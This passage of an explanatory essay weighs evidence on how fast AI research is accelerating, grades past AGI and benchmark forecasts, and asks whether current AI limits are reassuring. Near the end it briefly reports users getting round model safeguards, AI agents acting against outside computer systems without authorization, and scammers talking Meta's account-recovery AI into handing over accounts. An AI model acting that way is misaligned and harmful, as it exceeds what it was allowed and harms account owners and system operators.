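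METR's uncertainty also carries over to projections of the speed-up. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, its excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. Two more periods of the same growth would bring progress to about 9.6 times the old rate by November 2027. But nobody measured the May figure precisely, and if it was 1.4 instead, the same calculation gives 3.1 times the old rate.

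The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so a mistake in either would shift several of the dates together.

### Anthropic's automation figures

The automation method uses Anthropic's own figures on who does its research. In September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the 26% figure, which is for August. Anthropic put the share for February at under 1%. People still supervise Claude on the work it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

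In the tweet that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to nearly full automation by the end of that year. The projected date depends heavily on the type of curve. If February's share was 1%, a straight line from 1% to 26% in six months reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential through the same two points reaches 100% in November 2026, the month METR reported that AI was still mainly an assistant. An S-curve would pass 90% early in 2027, but the last few per cent could take as long as all the rest if they contain the hardest decisions.

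The share also depends on how Anthropic counts tasks. If Claude leads a thousand small tasks and a person leads the one that determines what the next model will be, the share overstates how close research is to running without people.

### Reasons for doubt

METR studied only one company, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The best public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show a much smaller change. Zvi grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

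Including unreleased models could also exaggerate the trend, unless METR treated old and new models alike. If it dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months before release, 15 months of progress would appear to take 12, and a steady trend would seem to have sped up by a quarter. METR's data do include one unreleased model from 2022, so not all the unreleased models are new.

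The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. A company that builds its own index may also unintentionally improve its models most on the tests it watches. METR lists the first problem among its limitations, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 20% below normal, the acceleration relative to a normal rate is about 1.5 instead of 1.9. But METR thinks the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects have grown, and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

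The staff reports add little to the index. According to Infobae, METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. In one METR study cited by the AI Futures Project, AI sped developers up by only 4–20%, though METR suspected that this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

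The 80% attributed to AI is the hardest figure to defend, because Imas and Garicano credit much of the same acceleration to spending and other inputs. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so more staff, more chips for experiments and better data could also have contributed. The two accounts may partly overlap, because a company that spends more on AI agents is both buying an input and using AI for research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical 2025 essay, attributes the pace of progress more to competition between companies than to technical skill. Competition has hardly weakened since, so it could also explain some of the recent effort.

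AI can speed up research without the speed-up sustaining itself. METR introduced a paper in July by asking whether it could sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's later findings at Anthropic. AI could double the rate of progress once, making the graph of progress steeper but still straight, if each further gain in AI were just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

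People who accept similar evidence still make different forecasts. In *Automating AI Research*, written in May, six months before METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that AI able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at just under 30%. The post found that when results are cheap and easy to check, AI handles software tasks about 20 times longer than it does on METR's standard tasks. Coding therefore looks nearly automated, while the rest of research is much further behind.

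Zvi reads METR's report as confirming what the companies had been saying, and he changed his own estimates only a little. He was more interested in other people's surprise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 15–30% this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, although six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated speedup factor of at least 1.5 for its Opus 5.5 model. Zvi also suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, since METR says that some of the findings that most influenced it are missing. But METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

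### From automated research to AGI

A Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't have to be AGI. It could outperform every researcher at Anthropic and still be unable to learn a bookkeeper's job over several weeks or calm an angry customer. It would lead to AGI only by finding ways to build AI that can do such work.

To do that without waiting for people, it would need good judgement about which problems to work on. It would also need enough chips to test its ideas, or a way to learn more from each test. And it would have to keep making discoveries as they became harder, which would require either that $r$ is above 1 or that companies keep adding hardware.

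The improvements would then have to spread to work unlike AI research. An AI researcher can often see within days whether a change raised a benchmark score, while a school may need a year to find out whether a new teaching method helped. An automated researcher could look for training methods that need less feedback, but it would need a way to tell whether they worked. That may be hard, because good tests of learning and social cognition are scarce and AI is still bad at designing tests.

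Some steps also take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Developers have to train a new model before they can benefit from a better training method. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress after automation. Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

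The November forecast leaves little time for any of this. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and take 50% for TED-AI, the middle of the forecast's range. Since AI that beats experts at virtually everything would also beat them at AI research, these numbers imply a 71% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 if SAR does. Someone who agreed with the forecast about SAR but thought TED-AI had only a 30% chance of following by then would put TED-AI before 2028 at 21%. Both figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the whole industry for one in September, however, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

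## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 until that year ends. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed for us to see how such forecasts tend to go wrong.

### How to grade a forecast

Before anyone can grade a forecast, it needs fixed wording, a date and a probability. Without a probability, a miss is hard to interpret, because a forecaster who wrote "probably" may have meant 55% or 95%. The grader also needs a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

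$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, the expected score is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. Answering 0% raises it to 0.30 and answering 50% raises it to 0.25.

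In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the forecasters had assigned to this outcome.

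| Group | Probability given | Brier score if the result counts as gold | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

Both groups did much worse than someone answering 50%. For comparison, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in earlier tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

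The last column matters because the AI medals were unofficial. The companies tested their models on a computerised approximation of the exam, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The institute counted gold-level performance as a yes. If the question had required the organisers to award a medal, the answer would have been no, and the superforecasters would have had the better score with the same forecast.

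The outcome of one question is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen, so graders need to average over many questions.

### Dates that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction still hasn't come true more than forty years after that deadline.

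Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023 and the country still has too few. Those numbers show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't directly test his claim about performance, because software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them in the rest of their work.

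By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five of the 11 forecasts it follows, and only one had come true. In that one, Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano that an AI would reach gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Hinton's forecast was one of the four that failed. The others were Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

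One in five is a poor record, but the site picks "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are probably bolder than most. Marking each forecast as a hit or a miss also doesn't show how late an event was. Simon, who was wrong by decades, gets the same mark as Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that Amodei was probably wrong but that the true figure may have been quite high.

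Todd estimates that when the heads of AI companies predicted something would happen in six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This correction is useful for forecasts about the next year or so, but nobody knows whether it also applies to AGI.

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Of 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to judge because it doesn't account for how difficult the forecasts were. It would be impressive if everyone else had given each forecast a 10% chance, but poor if they had all thought the forecasts very likely to come true.

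Some cautious forecasts were also correct. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. *2025 in AI predictions* lists his prediction as correct.

### Progress that forecasters underestimated

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Models did far better on MATH, a set of competition problems, than AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that events they called 20% likely happened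 closer to 20% of the time, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

The 2022 tournament had a similar result. The table shows the probabilities its two main groups gave to outcomes that models later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
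| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy, weapons and climate technology. Forecasters overestimated progress in some fields outside AI. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

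Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where both rules tend to do well. Still, a forecaster who departs from a trend should have a specific reason.

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

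| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
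| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The revenue forecast was off by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that tripling revenue from the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

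The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

The expert panel LEAP was further off. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic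 to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Most LEAP panelists answered months later, with more evidence, and expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter, so its respondents probably followed AI more closely and expected more of it.

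Todd blames his errors partly on how he read benchmark scores. If a score tends to double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same two points each time will predict much too little progress. Todd also placed his forecasts between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress continued at the faster rate.

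The largest apparent miss is in mathematics, but it is not yet confirmed. In December 2024, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance for that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The 5% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90 if the proof holds, and 0.0025 if it fails and no other proof succeeds by the end of the year. Todd says full validation could take several years.

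Not every review finds that experts predicted AI milestones too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts for 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers "just right" overall as of 2023. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

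Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for the underestimates. One is that AI abilities rise together, so dozens of missed benchmarks may amount to a single mistake about the general trend, which even good forecasters could make. The other is that superforecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts slightly, works badly for AI. The first explanation would be enough for the 2022 tournament alone, but it is harder to accept once Steinhardt's contests and LEAP are included, because forecasters had several chances to correct the mistake along the way. The repeated underestimates are a reason to suspect that superforecasters' AGI dates are somewhat late, though they don't show by how many years.

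### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included many numbers so that it could be checked later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen around May 2028. Todd's later estimate of 70–90% would put the same event between mid-2027 and early 2028.

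The average combines very different results. In the scenario, coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September and calls this remarkably close. That description is generous for a forecast made only a few months ahead. By Epoch AI's count, the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year.

Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the prediction. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time. The authors graded revenue and company valuations together, at 80% of the predicted pace. Someone, apparently one of them, explained in a reply to Second Thoughts that revenue alone was ahead.

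The result for coding uplift was low mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. It wrote the scenario before METR published its study finding that AI tools slowed developers down. It now thinks that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that uplift reached about that level only late in the year.

Authors who grade themselves can choose flattering measures, though 65% is not a very flattering result. Outside evidence is also mixed. Naam found the scenario's time horizons far too long for real work, but METR's estimate of AI's speed-up at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario's schedule. A critic and a supporter can both cite accurate figures, so whether *AI 2027* looks "on track" or "behind" depends on the measure used.

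The scenario also described the path its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast, which was later. They therefore expected some slippage.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, already had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he described how AI might develop over the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Among the exceptions, the US limited chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy earlier than he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

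### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The same group has changed its published dates a lot. In December 2025, eight months after its scenario, a new model put the median for an Automated Coder at May 2031 and for superintelligence at July 2034. According to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, these dates were about four years later than the old model's, partly because the new one allowed for shortages of power, data centres and chips. The group then moved the dates earlier in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. In November, 11 months after the new model, it said that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build than an Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027, more than three years before the December date for an Automated Coder.

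Other forecasters moved their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 people and groups who have published at least two precise forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, attributed the later dates to people realising how jagged AI's performance was. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch chose people it thought had the best records and says it stretched some of their definitions to make them comparable.

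Forecasters are right to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but the size of the revision can mislead, because a modest change in probability can move the median date by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 36% chance by 2032, 50% by 2035 and 70% by 2045. Adding ten percentage points to each figure moves the median from 2035 to 2033, while subtracting ten moves it to 2040.

Predictable revisions are a worse sign because, as FutureSearch points out, a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next month should move it now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, and repeated swings suggest overreaction.

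A rough test can show whether a forecaster changes their probabilities too much. If the probabilities are sound, the squares of all the changes, including the final one to 0 or 1, should add up to $p(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the first probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that average is 0.25. Going from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and down to 20% again already adds up to $3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.27$, before the question has resolved. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who often exceeds the expected total is reacting to noise. Outsiders can rarely apply this test to AGI forecasts, because most people publish a new median year without the probabilities that AGI will arrive by fixed years.

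The swing in forecasts in 2025 and 2026 seems to reflect both new evidence and a slow reaction to earlier evidence. The new evidence included METR's study of Anthropic. But thezvi argues that many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. A date that moved by more than three years in less than one year could easily move by as much again, so the latest median alone is a poor basis for planning.

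### Always twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the record of AGI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They started with 257 statements about AI made since 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions current in 2012 looked much like older ones that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

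A date about twenty years away is convenient because it's close enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The clustering of forecasts around that distance doesn't prove that people chose dates for this reason. If everyone had picked a year at random from the next fifty, a fifth of the dates would have fallen in the same ten-year window, so the excess is real but moderate. A good forecaster will also say twenty years when AGI is twenty years away. Simon's twenty-year forecast in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2012 pointed to 2032, Metaculus's latest median date for the first general AI system.

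Current forecasts no longer stay a fixed number of years away. According to Hadshar, Metaculus's median forecast for that system was 2040 in October 2022, or about 18 years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away. The median for the weaker system was 2028 on both dates, so it went from about six years away to two. Readers will soon be able to check the 2028 forecast, which they could never do if it always stayed twenty years away.

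### Benchmark forecasts and AGI dates

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. This gives little support for adopting the AGI dates of the people who were best at predicting benchmarks.

AGI forecasts are harder to check because the questions are much vaguer than those about benchmarks. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey shortly afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined this time as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. The second figure should have been higher, since it allowed twenty more years. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, but the wording probably explains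 most of the difference. Benchmark questions leave less room for disagreement about what counts, because a program does the scoring.

A forecast of next year's score can rely on a recent trend, but a forecast for 2045 depends on whether that trend lasts, what replaces it and what governments do. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of forecasts as long as 25 years, and researchers can't quickly run more.

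Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not show how useful the systems are. The AI Digest's respondents came very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but badly underestimated revenue. Someone could also predict every score correctly and overestimate the systems' usefulness by assuming that employers could hand work over to them.

Few forecasts of AGI itself have reached their target dates, apart from those that failed long ago. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as unresolved, and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade.

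Anthropic's forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of the date and had to define the milestone more precisely to discuss it. Without an agreed test, people may still disagree after the deadline about whether the forecast came true.

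The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. The two groups' Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both below 0.01 if he doesn't.

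## Judging whether current limits are reassuring

Nobody can settle the Bostrom question until 2030, and employers, students and governments have to make plans before then. Many of them skip the forecasts and point to what AI still can't do. Written out as an argument, their reassurance looks like this:

1. AI lacks some human functions.
2. It will go on lacking them for a long time.
3. AI can't cause serious disruption or harm without them.
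4. So there is plenty of time.

AI currently lacks some human functions. This is reassuring only if AI will continue to lack them for a long time and those same functions are necessary for causing harm, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, machines may well be unable to do general housework for decades, but they don't need that ability to break into a bank's computers.

### How long past limits lasted

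One way to check the claim about duration is to look up old statements about what AI couldn't do. Marcus and Davis's 2023 list of failures is useful because it names particular tasks. The Yale Review quotes a much broader claim that LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made in 2022. Quillette's October 2025 essay *Terminators and Parrots* rejects the idea that language models only repeat their training data, but denies that they can reason or plan across many domains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction in an April 2025 essay and repeated it that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

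| Who and when | What AI could not or would not do | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Browning, 2022 | Approximate human intelligence, ever, if trained on language alone | Still stands, but is hard to test because leading models also learn from images and from practising tasks |
| Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Multiply five-digit numbers | Overturned by October 2025, judging by GPT-5's full marks in mathematics |
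| Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Obey the instruction "don't make stuff up" | Still largely true; Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly |
| Marcus, for the end of 2025 | Solve more than four of the tasks on his list with Miles Brundage | Held until the deadline |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest | Unsettled; success at persuading people to donate or change their minds wouldn't be enough to refute it |
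| Quillette, October 2025 | Do well, for the most part, at new kinds of tasks without special training | Overturned for puzzle games in September 2026, unless Astra had practised on similar ones; open for messier work |
| ARC Prize Foundation, 2026 | Learn new games as efficiently as people | Overturned in September 2026 |
| ARC Prize Foundation, April 2026 | Produce paradigm-shifting innovations | Still stands |

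Of the eight claims, those that failed concerned tasks with a right answer or a clear win, and they held for a few months to about two years. Admitting ignorance and inventing new ideas have proved harder for AI. This pattern comes from eight hand-picked claims, which can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Marcus's prediction for 2025 deserves more credit than the other claims that still stand, because it had a deadline and could have been proved wrong. Almost no result could disprove a claim that AI lacks "deep" reasoning, since its defenders can always say that the reasoning wasn't deep enough.

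We can roughly estimate how long the current limits might last, at least for work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours at the same success rate would take 4.9 doublings in task length. That would take nearly eight years at the 19-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's 80% results, or about two years at the five-month doubling time implied by its 50% results. Even Naam points out that steady exponential growth would close a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. Anyone who expects the limits to last therefore has to explain why the slower rate should continue.

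### Moving the goalposts and correcting the test

When a model passes a test and sceptics ask for a harder one, AI's supporters often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sceptics make the same accusation. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus and Davis thought they had lowered the standard for AGI and called it an "epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus and Davis asked Shane Legg on X for his opinion, and by their account he agreed with them.

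Replacing a test is fair if it had a flaw that would matter regardless of who passed it. The Turing test rewards machines for sounding human, and some researchers rejected it as a measure of intelligence long before any machine could pass. The ARC Prize Foundation had a good reason to replace its first two benchmarks, because it believed developers had trained models on similar puzzles. It also published the rules and human results for ARC-AGI-3 while the best models were still scoring below 1%.

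AI passing a test is not in itself a sign that the test was flawed. Suppose someone cites AI's inability to do research-level mathematics as proof that it can't reason. If they then learn of Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and decide that mathematics never required reasoning, they are keeping their conclusion without the evidence they gave for it. Sceptics can guard against this by writing down in advance which result would change their minds, and supporters can do the same for results that would disappoint them.

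### Whether language models lack a world model

LeCun's argument about world models would greatly strengthen the claim about duration if it worked, because it offers a cause for the gap. He thinks people can plan because they can predict the consequences of their actions, and Kahn reports that he said at Davos he couldn't imagine building agents without this ability. In his view, text can't teach this ability because language is easy compared with the physical world, and a system can pass the bar exam without learning how objects behave. His company is trying to train world models on video, having them represent objects and concepts instead of predicting every pixel.

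The best reply comes from Ilya Sutskever, who argued in 2023 that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. Memorising how sentences about dropped glasses usually end is little help to a model in a new situation, and people write about an endless variety of situations. A model that represents glasses, floors and falling will predict better, so training should push it towards such a representation.

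Newer results partly support Sutskever. Astra beat people at unfamiliar games, which required it to plan by predicting the consequences of its moves, though only in a very simple world. That would be hard to explain if the model couldn't represent cause and effect at all.

Mitchell argues more carefully in The Yale Review that the models' strange errors show that their world models, if they have any, are not like ours. Marcus and Davis suggested in 2023 that AGI may depend on planning with detailed world models that a system keeps up to date, and they took hallucinations as a sign that language models do this badly. Both criticisms fit the present evidence better than the claim that the models have no world model, but neither shows that the problem will last.

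Someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough still has to estimate how long it will take to find. Hassabis said in January that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, but he also gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Even LeCun doesn't argue for a long wait, since he calls world models "the next AI revolution".

### What AI can do without the missing functions

An AI can do serious damage without having every human ability. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an AI could still be very bad at housework and unable to remember the previous day's conversations. Models were already scoring 82% on the Cybench security contests by the end of 2025. According to the July 2026 column in the Oman Observer, Anthropic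 had warned that its Fable and Mythos models would be dangerous without safeguards. Users reportedly got round the safeguards quickly, and the US government then barred foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Several times in 2026, AI agents also acted against outside computer systems without authorization, although none of them had the full range of human abilities.

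AI's weaknesses can also cause harm. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would handle requests from people locked out of their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Scammers talked it into giving them more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including one belonging to the Obama White House. The columnist cites this to argue that language models can't take over most jobs. It also shows that a large company will hand over a job before AI can do it properly, which is a reason to worry about the limits rather than be reassured by them.

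AI that can do only part of a job could also hurt young workers. Suppose junior staff at an accounting firm mostly prepare drafts for senior staff to correct. If AI can write the drafts, the firm can keep all its current staff and stop hiring juniors. Nobody loses a job and the national unemployment rate barely changes, but graduates can't get entry-level jobs, and in ten years the firm may run short of senior staff. To see whether this is happening, economists have to compare young workers in occupations exposed to AI with young workers in other occupations.

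The head of the International Monetary Fund warned in January 2026 of an AI "tsunami" for young people and entry-level jobs. The warning alone is weak evidence, but even the column concedes that AI is already affecting the market for coding jobs.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly, so their argument doesn't rely on AI's limits. Interest in their essay grew after GPT-5 disappointed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't lead readers to reject the essay.

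They argue that AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, and that reaching that point takes four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and eventually software may be tailored to each person. Better models do little to speed up the last stage. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

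The two authors also separate deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. AI as Normal Technology gives several figures from before October 2025:

- Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.
- A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.
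- ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later.

They add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't holding anything up. In competitive fields the gains can also cancel out. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case file five times as many motions, the judge has more to read and neither client is better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without first making its goals match ours. They want many of the controls outside the AI system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and controlling AI, in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes. In a paper they co-wrote, they also urge developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's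 *Towards Science AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

The adoption figures show that the number of ChatGPT accounts doesn't prove that work has changed. But they are old, and one of them shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. When GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Revenue doesn't measure how deeply customers have changed their work, but businesses don't usually spend that much on a tool they have hardly begun to use.

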